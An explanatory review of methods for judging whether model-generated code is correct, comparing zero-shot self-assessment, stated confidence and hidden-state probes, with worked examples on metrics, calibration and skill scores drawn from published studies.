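# Asking a language model whether code is correct, compared with reading its hidden states

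## How a model is asked whether code is correct, and how the answer is scored

Large language models generate text, including source code, but much of the code they produce does not work. The usual way to check it is to run tests, but someone has to write the tests and set up a machine that can run unfamiliar code. Researchers have therefore looked for signals in the model itself that are easier to obtain. The simplest method is to give a model the task and the program and ask whether the program is correct. Another method uses a small classifier, trained to tell working programs from broken ones, to examine the model's hidden states, which are the numbers it computes while producing its answer. Papers on hidden states commonly report the model's own answer as a baseline. How much it means for the classifier to beat that baseline depends on how the researchers asked the question, what the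 classifier learned beforehand, and which score they report.

### The task, and a function with one wrong digit

*Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) defines the task formally. A program is labelled 1 if it passes every test in a set and 0 if it fails any. A predictor sees the specification and the program and must produce the label without running anything. Passing the tests stands in for doing what the specification asks, usually called functional correctness. But tests can miss edge cases, as *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out in its review of language models as judges of software.

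In one small example, the specification asks for the sum of the odd numbers at even positions in a list, and Python counts positions from zero.

```python
def add_odds(numbers):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, len(numbers), 2):
        if numbers[i] % 2 == 1:
            total += numbers[i]
    return total
```

The loop starts at position 1 and moves in steps of two, so it visits only odd positions. For the list [3, 4, 5, 7], the answer should be 3 + 5 = 8, but the function returns 7. Changing the 1 after `range(` to 0 fixes it. On [3, 3], the broken function returns the right answer, 3, so it would be labeled correct if that list were the only test.

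The function is lightly adapted from an example in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro and Devanbu, 2025). In that example, CodeLlama-7B, an open code model with about seven billion parameters, assigned the broken solution a higher probability than a correct one-liner. The likelihood of the code takes no extra work to obtain, but it is misleading here, which is one reason to ask the model directly instead.

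A model that judges whether code is correct without worked examples or training for the task is a zero-shot judge. Its answer is a self-assessment if it also wrote the program, and it is an external judge if another model did. The prompt can be identical in both cases, since it need not say who wrote the program. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) note in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that language models typically have no explicit way to distinguish their own output from text someone else supplied.

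### Ways of putting the question

The simplest method is to ask the model for a verdict. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) give the model the problem and the candidate program, ask whether the implementation is correct, and require a one-token answer, Yes or No. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a model processes text. Before it outputs a token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Campos and colleagues take the more probable of the two answers as the verdict, which should be No for `add_odds`.

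A Yes or No verdict leaves out the probability the model gave it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives Yes a probability of 0.55 for the broken function and 0.90 for the repaired one. Both verdicts are Yes, so the first is wrong, but the probabilities still rank the repaired function higher. P(True), a method named by Kadavath and colleagues, uses the probability as the score. They showed a model one of its own answers, offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and recorded the probability of the first. Their tasks included HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that later papers on code still use. Without examples in the prompt, the probabilities tended to lie near 0.5, where a small shift changes the verdict.

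Papers word the question differently. Ribeiro and Devanbu ask whether the code is correct, fill in "True" as the reply, and measure the probability the model assigns to that word. Campos and colleagues use the probability of "Yes". Both scores are probabilities of an affirmative answer, but the same model may give different numbers under the two wordings.

With verbalised confidence, the model writes its confidence as text, such as "80" or "high". The method goes back to *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), which fine-tuned GPT-3 to add a confidence level to its answers to arithmetic questions. The same paper also trained GPT-3 to express confidence through the probability of the token "True", a couple of months before P(True) appeared. A typical prompt today needs no fine-tuning. The one in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like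 Human?* (2025) requests a confidence score between 0 and 100 after the answer, in a fixed format that a script can extract. A good judge would write a low number for `add_odds`.

Stated confidence needs only text, so it works with models whose owners expose no probabilities. Some experimenters lose this advantage by also using token probabilities. Ribeiro and Devanbu, for example, offer seven levels from "Very low" to "Very high", place them at equal steps between −1 and 1, and weight the value by the probability that the model produces those words. Their "verbalised confidence" therefore combines a stated level with a token probability, and it can behave differently from a stated number such as "80" used alone.

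Finally, the model may write out an analysis before giving its verdict. With `add_odds`, it could trace the loop on a four-element list and notice that position 0 never comes up. A model that answers in one token has to reach its verdict without any written steps. However, the analysis can be long. In preliminary runs with gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, Campos and colleagues found that it generated a median of about 1,100 tokens per candidate at medium effort. They chose instead to make the model answer directly by writing the start of its final reply for it, which lowered accuracy somewhat. They did this partly because reasoning of varying length would also change the position at which they read the hidden state.

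Bui and colleagues ask the code models that wrote the programs, which have 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, whether the code is correct. They also ask o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Because o4-mini did not write the programs and also differs from the code models in ability and in whether it reasons, we can learn little about self-assessment itself from a gap between their results.

### Hidden states and probes

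The rival method reads a model's hidden states. The model splits text into tokens and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at each position by adding a correction computed from that vector and the vectors at earlier positions. The vector at a given layer and position is a hidden state. Bui and colleagues describe Code Llama-7B as having 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A 60-token program therefore produces 1,920 hidden states, or close to eight million numbers, and the experimenter has to choose which hidden states to use.

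The choice of token matters because a hidden state reflects only the text up to and including its own token. At the digit 1 in `range(1`, the hidden state can reflect the mistake but not the loop body that follows. The last token of the code is the first whose hidden state can reflect the whole program. In their main experiment, Bui and colleagues use the last token of the entire response, at the last layer, reasoning that it has the most context behind it. Campos and colleagues mainly use the last token of the judging prompt, immediately before the model answers Yes or No. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, uses the last token of the task description. A signal found there must be a forecast of whether the model will solve the task, since the model has not yet written any code. Other work combines positions; *Introspective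 Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) joins the states of several tokens or feeds a classifier the whole sequence.

The classifier is called a probe. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights so that the value is high for programs that passed their tests and low for programs that failed. Campos and colleagues trained a linear probe of this kind on 512 programs that passed and 512 that failed. Bui and colleagues added two intermediate layers, of 128 and 64 units, between the hidden state and the output, which lets the probe detect patterns that a weighted sum would miss.

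In a related technique, Ribeiro and Devanbu find a correctness direction using pairs of programs for the same task, one correct and one not. They subtract the model's hidden state for one program from its hidden state for the other, then extract the main axis along which these differences vary. A new program's score is how far its hidden state lies along that axis. This is simpler than fitting thousands of weights, but it still uses labels, because someone has to know which program in each pair is correct.

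A successful probe shows that correctness can be decoded from the hidden state. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that this does not show that the model relies on that information when it produces an answer. A model can therefore answer Yes to `add_odds` even when a probe on its hidden states flags the function as broken.

The two methods are closer relatives than they look. A model obtains its token probabilities by normalising the hidden state of the last layer and taking weighted sums of it, one set of weights for each token in the vocabulary, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. It follows that

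log [ P(Yes) / P(No) ] = (u_Yes − u_No) · h,

where h is the normalised hidden state at the last token of the prompt and the two u's are the weights for the two answers. For a linear probe with output q, the corresponding line is

log [ q / (1 − q) ] = w · h + b.

The zero-shot judge's score and the probe's score are both weighted sums of a hidden state. The probe may use an earlier layer, which helps it in some models, but the larger difference is where the weights come from. The judge's weights, the u's, are a by-product of training on text in general. The experimenter fits the probe's w and b to programs with known test results, often from the same benchmark used in the evaluation. The constant b alone helps, because fitting it adjusts the probe's score to the share of programs in this collection that fail, information that a zero-shot judge doesn't have.

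The comparison is uneven because the probe, unlike the judge, is trained on labelled programs. Those labels come from running tests, which both methods are supposed to avoid. Bui and colleagues report that preparing the training data for 24,890 generated programs took about 86 hours on one graphics processor. The probe then trains in about a minute and needs 0.6 milliseconds per program. Probing is also a white-box method, so it requires access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models do not give.

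Comparing a probe with a judge is still reasonable, since someone who already has many tested programs may want to know what a probe would add. But when the probe does better, either the hidden states or the labels could be responsible. A control can separate the two by giving another method the same labels without the hidden states. Bui and colleagues include such a control. They train classifiers of the same size on encodings of the finished code from two older code models, CodeBERT and CodeT5+. Those results are a better baseline than the judge for measuring what the hidden states contribute.

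### Accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and AUC

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. For example, a judge is given 100 programs, of which 40 are correct. It accepts 50, of which 30 are correct, and rejects the other 50, of which 40 are incorrect. Its verdicts are right for 70 of the 100 programs, so its accuracy is 0.70.

Precision and recall are calculated for one label at a time. For the label "correct", precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, here 30 of 50, or 0.60. Recall is the share of correct programs that the judge accepted, here 30 of 40, or 0.75. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67 and is always closer to the lower of the two. For the label "incorrect", the same judge has a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.73.

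Many papers merge the two sets of scores into one by class-weighted averaging, which weights each label's score by the share of programs that carry the label. Weighted precision here is 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.72. Weighted recall is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.70, the same as the accuracy. Weighted recall always equals accuracy. If a label covers n of N programs and the judge gets c of those n right, its recall is c/n and its weight is n/N, so it adds c/N to the average. Adding up over the labels gives the number of right verdicts divided by N, which is the accuracy. The equality also appears in the documentation for *sklearn.metrics.recall_score*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn.

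Weighted recall equals accuracy, so a table that reports both has a redundant column. Bui and colleagues print such tables, and the two columns match in row after row. They also say that the self-assessing models have competitive precision but low recall. Because the recall is weighted, this means that the models' accuracy is low. It doesn't show that they miss many cases of one label, as low ordinary recall would.

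AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to scores such as P(True) or a probe's output, and needs no cut-off between Yes and No. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct program gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. If two correct programs score 0.9 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct program scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

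AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether code scored 0.8 passes 80 per cent of the time. That property, calibration, needs separate measures. For the same reason, a judge can look useless by accuracy but good by AUC. In the invented case above, the judge gives 0.55 to the broken function and 0.90 to the repaired one. It calls both correct, so its accuracy is 50 per cent, but its AUC is 1 because it ranks the repaired function higher. A paper that reports AUC for the probe but only yes/no accuracy for the judge leaves out how well the judge's scores rank the code.

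AUC can also mislead, because researchers usually pool programs from many problems. A score that only tracks how hard the problem is will then do well, since most programs for hard problems fail. Campos and colleagues therefore also compute AUC within problems, comparing only programs written for the same task.

### What a judge scores by never changing its answer

Some judges give the same verdict whatever the code. Their scores follow from simple algebra, and the results look more respectable than they should.

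Let the constant answer be right for a share p of the programs. Accuracy is p. For the label the judge always gives, precision is p, since it applies the label to everything and is right that often, and recall is 1, since it misses none. F1 for that label is 2p/(1 + p). For the other label, recall is 0. Precision there is zero divided by zero, because the judge never uses the label, and scikit-learn counts this as 0 by default. F1 is then 0 as well. Weighting the two labels by p and 1 − p gives:

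- weighted precision: p × p + (1 − p) × 0 = p²
- weighted recall: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
- weighted F1: p × 2p/(1 + p) = 2p²/(1 + p)

| Share p for which the constant answer is right | Accuracy and weighted recall | Weighted precision | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

For Code Llama-7B judging its own HumanEval solutions, Bui and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.61, a precision of 0.37, a recall of 0.61 and an F1 of 0.46. Of those 1,640 solutions, 996 (0.607) failed their tests. A judge that answered "incorrect" every time would get the same four figures, and rounding leaves little room for any other pattern of answers. If the model had accepted just twenty programs and been right about ten of them, its weighted precision would have risen to about 0.57. The 0.61 accuracy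 therefore almost certainly reflects how often Code Llama-7B fails at HumanEval, not how well it judges code.

Accuracy therefore needs to be compared with the majority share, which is the accuracy of always giving the more common label. This share varies widely between datasets. In Bui and colleagues' data, 53 per cent of the HumanEval solutions by DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B are correct, while 88 per cent of its solutions to DevEval, a benchmark of tasks inside existing software projects, are incorrect. An accuracy of 0.75 would be 22 points above the majority share on HumanEval but 13 points below it on DevEval.

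Accuracy can also understate how well a model distinguishes correct code from incorrect code. Campos and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for the two labels, which is 50 per cent for any constant answer. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, 80.4 per cent of gpt-oss-20b's solutions pass, the model accepts 44.6 per cent of all its solutions, and its balanced accuracy is 62.8 per cent. These figures imply that it accepted about half of the working programs and rejected about three quarters of the broken ones. Its plain accuracy was therefore roughly 55 per cent, about 25 points below what it would have scored by answering Yes every time.

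## Stated confidence compared with test results

If a model's confidence is well calibrated, a developer can skim the programs it scores at 0.8 and read the ones it scores at 0.4 line by line. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) was an early, broad test of calibration on generated code. Newer models have replaced the three it tested, so its numbers are mainly of historical interest, but current models still show the gap it found between calibration and ranking.

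### Three models and 6,152 tasks

The models were GPT-3.5 and Codex, both from OpenAI, and CodeGen2, an open model with 16 billion parameters. Each gave one answer per task, always taking the most probable next token.

The 164 HumanEval problems and 880 from MBPP, another set of short Python exercises, asked for a whole function. Another 1,988 tasks asked for one missing line in a function from DyPyBench, a collection of 50 open-source Python projects with their test suites. The rest asked for a repair to a one-line bug, 120 from Defects4J and 3,000 from ManySStuBs4J. ManySStuBs4J has no tests, so Spiess and colleagues counted a repair as correct only if it matched the original fix exactly. Exact matching is much stricter than running tests, since about half of GPT-3.5's completions that passed the tests on DyPyBench differed from the original line.

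GPT-3.5 passed the tests on 72 per cent of MBPP, 65 per cent of HumanEval, 33 per cent of the line completions and 19 per cent of the Defects4J repairs. CodeGen2 repaired none of the Defects4J bugs and under 1 per cent of the others, so Spiess and colleagues left it out of the repair results.

They compared five measures of confidence. Two come from the likelihood of the code, calculated as the average or the product of its token probabilities. Two come from the True/False question. These are plain P(True) and a normalised version, which divides P(True) by the combined probability of "True" and "False". The fifth is verbalised confidence, for which they entered 0.5 when a model failed to produce a number after several tries. This affected at most about 4 per cent of GPT-3.5's answers on average, but up to 14 per cent of Codex's. In the three measures that involve a question, each model assessed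 only its own output.

### Two error measures, worked on ten programs

Expected calibration error, or ECE, starts by sorting programs into bins of similar confidence. In each bin it compares the average confidence with the share of programs that passed, then averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · | pass_m − conf_m |

Here n_m is the number of programs in bin m, N is the total number of programs, pass_m is the share of programs in the bin that passed, and conf_m is their average confidence.

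The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

B = (1 / N) · Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Lower is better for both. Suppose a judge gives ten programs these confidences:

| Program | Confidence | Passed tests | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| B | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| C | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
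| D | 0.9 | no | 0.81 |
| E | 0.9 | no | 0.81 |
| F | 0.7 | yes | 0.09 |
| G | 0.7 | no | 0.49 |
| H | 0.7 | no | 0.49 |
| I | 0.7 | no | 0.49 |
| J | 0.7 | no | 0.49 |

Three of the five programs with a stated confidence of 0.9 passed, so the gap between confidence and pass rate is 0.3. One of the five at 0.7 passed, so the gap is 0.5. Each bin holds half the programs, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.40. The squared errors for the ten programs add up to 3.70, so the Brier score is 0.37.

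Whether 0.37 is bad depends on how many programs pass. Someone who never looks at the code but knows that a share r of it passes can give every program the confidence r. That person is off by 1 − r on the programs that pass and by r on the rest, so the Brier score is r(1 − r)² + (1 − r)r², which simplifies to r(1 − r). With four passes in ten, it is 0.24. The skill score measures the improvement over this base-rate guess:

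skill = (B_ref − B) / B_ref, where B_ref = r(1 − r)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and always guessing the base rate scores 0. The judge in the table scores (0.24 − 0.37) / 0.24 = −0.54, so its confidences are worse than guessing 0.4 every time.

ECE alone doesn't show whether a model's confidence is more informative than the base-rate guess. That guess assigns every program the overall pass rate, so all programs fall in one bin and ECE is zero, even though the guess doesn't distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. Skill scores tend to be small in practice. Spiess and colleagues note that the German weather service treats a skill score of 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

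### Raw confidence rarely beat the base rate

Spiess and colleagues give raw skill scores for 65 combinations of model, confidence measure and task collection. Only four are above zero, all from the True/False question. The highest is +0.05, for GPT-3.5 on the 120 Defects4J bugs. They also plotted confidence against correctness for that task and saw no sign of good calibration. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5's normalised True/False score was +0.01.

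Verbalised confidence was a worse predictor than the base rate in all 13 combinations tested, with skill scores from −0.17 down to −2.72. GPT-3.5 had the lowest score, on Defects4J, where 19 per cent of its repairs passed and its ECE was 0.60. Those figures would fit an average stated confidence of nearly 80 per cent.

The average token probability was usually too high. Among line completions where it exceeded 0.9, only 52 per cent passed. The product of the token probabilities is usually too low, because it shrinks with every token. Sixty tokens at 0.95 each give a product of about 0.05. On HumanEval, where GPT-3.5 solved 65 per cent of the problems, the product had an ECE of 0.63, so it must have been close to zero for almost every solution. It still had the highest AUC of the five measures there, 0.77. Longer or less predictable solutions got lower products and failed more often, so the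 product helped rank solutions even though it was far too low as a probability.

### Rescaling changes the numbers and keeps the order

If a score has a useful order but the wrong values, a simple correction can help. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, to programs with known test results and converts each confidence p into a new one, q:

log [ q / (1 − q) ] = a · log [ p / (1 − p) ] + b

For the ten invented programs, the best fit is a = 1.33 and b = −2.51. This changes a stated confidence of 0.9 to 0.6 and 0.7 to 0.2, matching the pass rates in the two bins. ECE falls from 0.40 to 0, the Brier score falls to 0.20, and skill rises from −0.54 to +0.17.

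Converting p to q doesn't change the AUC, because a higher p always gives a higher q as long as a is positive. Four programs passed and six failed, which makes 24 pairs of one passing and one failing program. The passing program has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is 17/24, or 0.71, before and after the conversion. Program D, which failed, still scores above program F, which passed.

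These figures flatter the method, because the fit and the score use the same ten programs. Spiess and colleagues fitted a and b on four fifths of each collection and applied them to the remaining fifth, rotating until every program had served as held-out data. The results for GPT-3.5 were:

| Measure | HumanEval: raw skill | Rescaled skill | AUC | Line completion: raw skill | Rescaled skill | AUC |
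|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | −1.70 | +0.15 | 0.77 | −0.03 | +0.07 | 0.67 |
| Average token probability | −0.18 | −0.02 | 0.61 | −0.87 | +0.08 | 0.68 |
| P(True) | −0.47 | +0.12 | 0.73 | −0.13 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| P(True), normalised | +0.01 | +0.14 | 0.74 | −0.15 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Verbalised confidence | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.54 | −0.92 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

Rescaled skill follows the AUC closely. The measures that ranked programs well on HumanEval became decent forecasts after rescaling. Verbalised confidence barely ranked them, so rescaling could not help it, and its rescaled skill never exceeded +0.02 across all models and tasks. For GPT-3.5, the True/False question worked on whole functions, including MBPP, where the normalised version reached +0.11. It was useless for single lines from real projects, where the likelihood of the code did better. For Codex, the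 question had almost no skill on whole functions either (at most +0.03), while the average token probability reached +0.14 on HumanEval.

Averaged over every measure, rescaling cut ECE from 0.32 to 0.03, but much of that improvement is misleading. When a score has no relation to correctness, the best fit sets the score's coefficient, a, near zero and gives every program a confidence close to the base rate. ECE then falls close to zero even though skill is also zero. Spiess and colleagues call this bucket collapse, and they omit the rescaled ECE wherever skill is below 0.05.

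The same limit applies when a team uses confidence to decide which verdicts to accept and which to pass to a person. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, tested three rescaling methods on seven models fine-tuned to detect defects or vulnerabilities. The methods often improved calibration scores but did not consistently improve these decisions. The models were trained classifiers, but the same reason applies to zero-shot judges. Platt scaling keeps the scores in the same order, so a wrong verdict that had one of the highest scores before scaling still has one afterwards.

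### What rescaling costs in labelled programs

Fitting a and b requires programs that someone has already tested. Spiess and colleagues found that it could take more than 64 programs before rescaling gave positive skill and lower ECE, and the results kept improving into the hundreds. On HumanEval, each of their fits used about 131 of the 164 solutions. A rescaled judge may still answer a zero-shot prompt, but its final score has been fitted to test results.

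It has also come close to being a probe. With h as the last layer's hidden state and the u's as the model's own weights for the two answers, Platt scaling turns the judge's log-odds into

a · (u_True − u_False) · h + b,

which has the same form as a linear probe's w · h + b. The rescaled judge is in effect a probe on the last layer that has to keep the direction the model already uses for its answer. Labels can only stretch that direction and move the cut-off. A full probe also chooses the direction.

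Part of the difference in Brier score or ECE between a raw judge and a trained probe arises because the judge lacks two fitted rescaling parameters. Rescaling the judge's confidence using the probe's training labels removes that part. AUC avoids the problem because an untrained judge's AUC is the same with or without rescaling.

A correction fitted on one dataset can also work poorly on another. Between HumanEval and MBPP the loss was small: using the other dataset's correction for GPT-3.5's normalised True/False score lowered average skill from 0.14 to 0.12. But when Spiess and colleagues fitted a correction for the product of token probabilities on line completions and applied it to whole functions, average skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28. A correction can also fail within a benchmark if a judge is overconfident about long programs and underconfident about short ones, and the errors cancel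 on average. *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation* (Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges, 2025) addresses this with methods that account for problem complexity, code length and programming language.

Labelled programs can also go into the prompt. Spiess and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 five earlier line completions, each marked True or False, before asking about a new one. Raw skill fell from −0.15 with no examples to −0.29 with five random ones. It rose to +0.08 with five examples chosen for their textual similarity to the new case, and rescaling raised it to +0.15, the best result in the study for line completion. This gain also depends on labels, because finding similar examples requires a large store of tested completions.

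### Newer models rank better on short functions and remain overconfident

The stated confidence of the 2024 models had an AUC between 0.43 and 0.60. Gros and Devanbu, two members of the same group, later found a much stronger signal in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025). They asked GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, each to state a confidence for every line of the programs it had written. Two stronger models had repaired the failing programs with the smallest change they could find, and a line counted as wrong if the repair altered it. GPT-4o's stated confidences had an AUC of 0.75 over all the data and 0.94 on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests.

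This is not a clean measure of progress since GPT-3.5, because the labels are for individual lines, the models could reason for about 400 tokens before answering, and the 0.94 is based on only 24 faulty programs. It does show that stated confidence about code can be informative. On RepoCod, which takes its functions from real GitHub projects, GPT-4o's AUC dropped to 0.63 and its raw skill to −0.98.

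Much stronger models show the same overconfidence on larger tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a model has to change several files in an existing project. A second instance of the same model inspected the project and the proposed change, without running anything, and estimated the probability that the change was correct. The skill scores below are calculated from the paper's Brier scores and success rates.

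| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate | Brier score | Skill | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.40 | −0.8 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.65 | −2.8 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.36 | −0.8 | 0.55 |

All three did worse than if they had always guessed their own overall success rate, and with 100 tasks, none of the AUCs is clearly above chance. Estimates made before any change was written had slightly higher AUCs, from 0.53 to 0.64. The differences are within the noise, and there is no evidence here that reading the finished code helped.

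Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing model to look for bugs before giving its estimate, and estimates fell for all three models. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by about the same amount on correct and incorrect changes (0.11 and 0.12), a shift that Platt scaling could also produce. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell by 0.16 on incorrect changes and 0.08 on correct ones, and its AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, though that difference could still be chance. Platt scaling of GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary estimates reduced ECE to 0.01. Their AUC was 0.58, so most of the rescaled estimates probably lie close to 35 per cent, which looks much like bucket collapse.

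The calibration of P(True) still varies widely by model. *Functional Entropy* (2026) reports ECE values for it from 0.09 to 0.35 on LiveCodeBench, and finds verbalised confidence poorly calibrated in general. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, and vice versa.

Gros and Devanbu also trained probes on their line labels, which makes it possible to see how much of a probe's lead comes from labels. Because GPT-4o's hidden states are not public, they ran its code through Qwen models and probed those. Over all the data, GPT-4o's raw stated confidence had a skill of −0.18, and the better probe had 0.17. Rescaling with two fitted numbers closed most of the gap, raising the stated confidence to 0.17, against 0.22 for the best rescaled probe. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, whose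 own hidden states they could read, a large gap remained after rescaling, with 0.10 for stated confidence and 0.33 for the probe.

Gros and Devanbu had trained those probes on programs from the same benchmarks as the test cases. They then held out one benchmark at a time and trained the probes on the other three. On HumanEval+, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench, both models' stated confidence had a higher AUC than either probe, by a wide margin for GPT-4o and sometimes by only 0.01 for Qwen. On RepoCod, the better probe was ahead by 0.03, and neither method had an AUC above 0.66.

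## Wrong code accepted and correct code rejected

A judge that answers Yes or No can accept a program that fails its tests (a false acceptance) or reject one that passes them (a false rejection). Accuracy counts both errors together, so it doesn't show which one a judge makes more often. Two studies from 2024 found judges that mostly accepted broken code, while two by another group, from 2025 and 2026, found judges that mostly rejected correct code. The later judges were newer models, but the prompts and programs also differed, and changing the prompt alone can turn one kind of judge into the other.

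### Four open models judge 356 C functions

Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2024), in *Helping LLMs Improve Code Generation Using Feedback from Testing and Static Analysis*, took 100 tasks from MBPP and rewrote them for C, with three tests each. Four open models wrote a function for every task: Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. All four functions compiled for 89 tasks, which left 356 functions. Of these, 201 passed their tests and 155 did not. Llama 3 70B had the most passes (58 of 89) and Gemma the fewest (41).

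Each model then judged all 356 functions, including its own, without being told who wrote them. It had to say whether each function matches the specification and solves the task, starting its answer with YES or NO. Dolcetti and colleagues tried four prompts. The first is plain zero-shot. The second adds two examples, a function that correctly adds two integers and one that subtracts them by mistake. The third instead adds an instruction to work step by step and give the reasoning along with the verdict. The fourth includes both the examples and the instruction.

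In the table below, the first figure in each cell is the percentage of the 155 broken functions that the judge accepted, and the second is the percentage of the 201 working functions that it rejected. Both figures follow from the paper's accuracy, precision and recall for each pairing of judge and code author.

| Judge | Plain | With examples | With reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 100 / 0 | 99 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 1 |
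| Llama 3 8B | 88 / 5 | 85 / 8 | 50 / 38 | 4 / 91 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79 / 5 | 75 / 5 | 48 / 22 | 61 / 13 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 75 / 13 | about 85 / 3 | 54 / 21 | 75 / 14 |

Under the plain prompt, Gemma answered YES to every function. Its F1 score on the functions written by Llama 3 70B was still 79 per cent, because most of those functions passed their tests. The other three models accepted at least three quarters of the broken functions. Even a YES from Llama 3 70B was weak evidence that a function was correct, since 61 per cent of the functions it accepted had passed their tests, compared with 56 per cent of all the functions.

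The two examples alone made little difference, but asking for reasoning made a large one, except with Gemma. False acceptances fell to around half, and false rejections rose. Balanced accuracy rose from 58 to 65 per cent for Llama 3 70B. It rose only from 54 to 56 per cent for Llama 3 8B, so that model mostly exchanged false acceptances for false rejections.

Llama 3 8B looked extremely strict under the combined prompt, which Dolcetti and colleagues used for their main results. It accepted only 24 of the 356 functions, and its accuracy on those written by Llama 3 70B was 35 per cent. With the plain prompt, it accepted 92 per cent of all the functions, and its accuracy on those by Llama 3 70B was 64 per cent, compared with the 65 per cent it would have scored by answering YES every time.

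The reasoning itself can't explain these shifts, because the required format put the YES or NO verdict before the reasoning. When the model wrote its verdict, only the instructions were different.

### Wrong programs that look right

In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) filtered out the most obviously broken programs and kept what they call counterfeits, wrong programs that pass a weak check. For HumanEval, a counterfeit had to pass at least 10 per cent of an enlarged test suite. For a set of LeetCode interview problems, it had to give a wrong answer without crashing or running out of time. For ODEX, a collection of tasks that use Python libraries, it only had to be valid Python and fairly short.

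One counterfeit, written by CodeLlama-34B, was meant to sort the values at even positions in a list and leave the others where they were. It splits the list into even-position and odd-position values, sorts the first group, and rebuilds the list by taking one value from each group in turn. This works if the list has an even length. A list of three, like the first example in the task description, has two values at even positions and only one at an odd position, so the program tries to read a value that doesn't exist and crashes.

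Each problem came with five correct programs and five counterfeits, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50 per cent. CodeLlama-34B, DeepSeek-Coder-33B and GPT-3.5 scored about 60 per cent on HumanEval and ODEX, and they were much better at recognising correct programs than counterfeits. GPT-4 scored about 80 per cent and was not biased towards answering "correct", though Gu and colleagues tested it on only some of the data.

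The models leaned towards accepting code even under conditions that should have made them more careful. The prompt included a correct and an incorrect example with an analysis of each, and the models wrote their own analysis before giving a verdict. The open models did this ten times per program and took the majority answer. Leaving out the analysis made the models slightly worse in most settings.

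A second experiment by Gu and colleagues suggests why. They removed the task description, showed the models a program and an input, and asked what the program would return. The models were far less accurate when the counterfeit's output was wrong. They often gave the output of a correct program, in some cases more often than the counterfeit's actual output. They probably guessed the program's purpose from its names and structure, then predicted the output that fit that purpose. A model that reads code this way will tend to judge incorrect code to be correct.

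GPT-4 made this mistake less often. One function for checking brackets began with a line that returned False for any text containing a closing bracket. Given the text "()", GPT-4 noticed the closing bracket but reasoned that the line didn't apply because the bracket came after an opening one. In another case, GPT-4 pointed out that a program counted only lower-case consonants, but called it correct on the assumption that capitals would not matter. The program failed one of the examples in the task.

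A given model's accuracy in judging programs for a problem was also almost unrelated to how often the model solved that problem itself.

### A model's own code and other models' code

A model might be worse at judging its own programs, because it assigned them high probability when writing them, and the error that led to a mistake may also affect its judgment. Gu and colleagues had several models judge one another's programs and found no sign of this. Models that did well on one model's programs also did well on the others', and counterfeits by stronger models were about as hard to detect as those by weaker ones. Only open models wrote the programs, so the experiment did not test how GPT-4 judges its own work.

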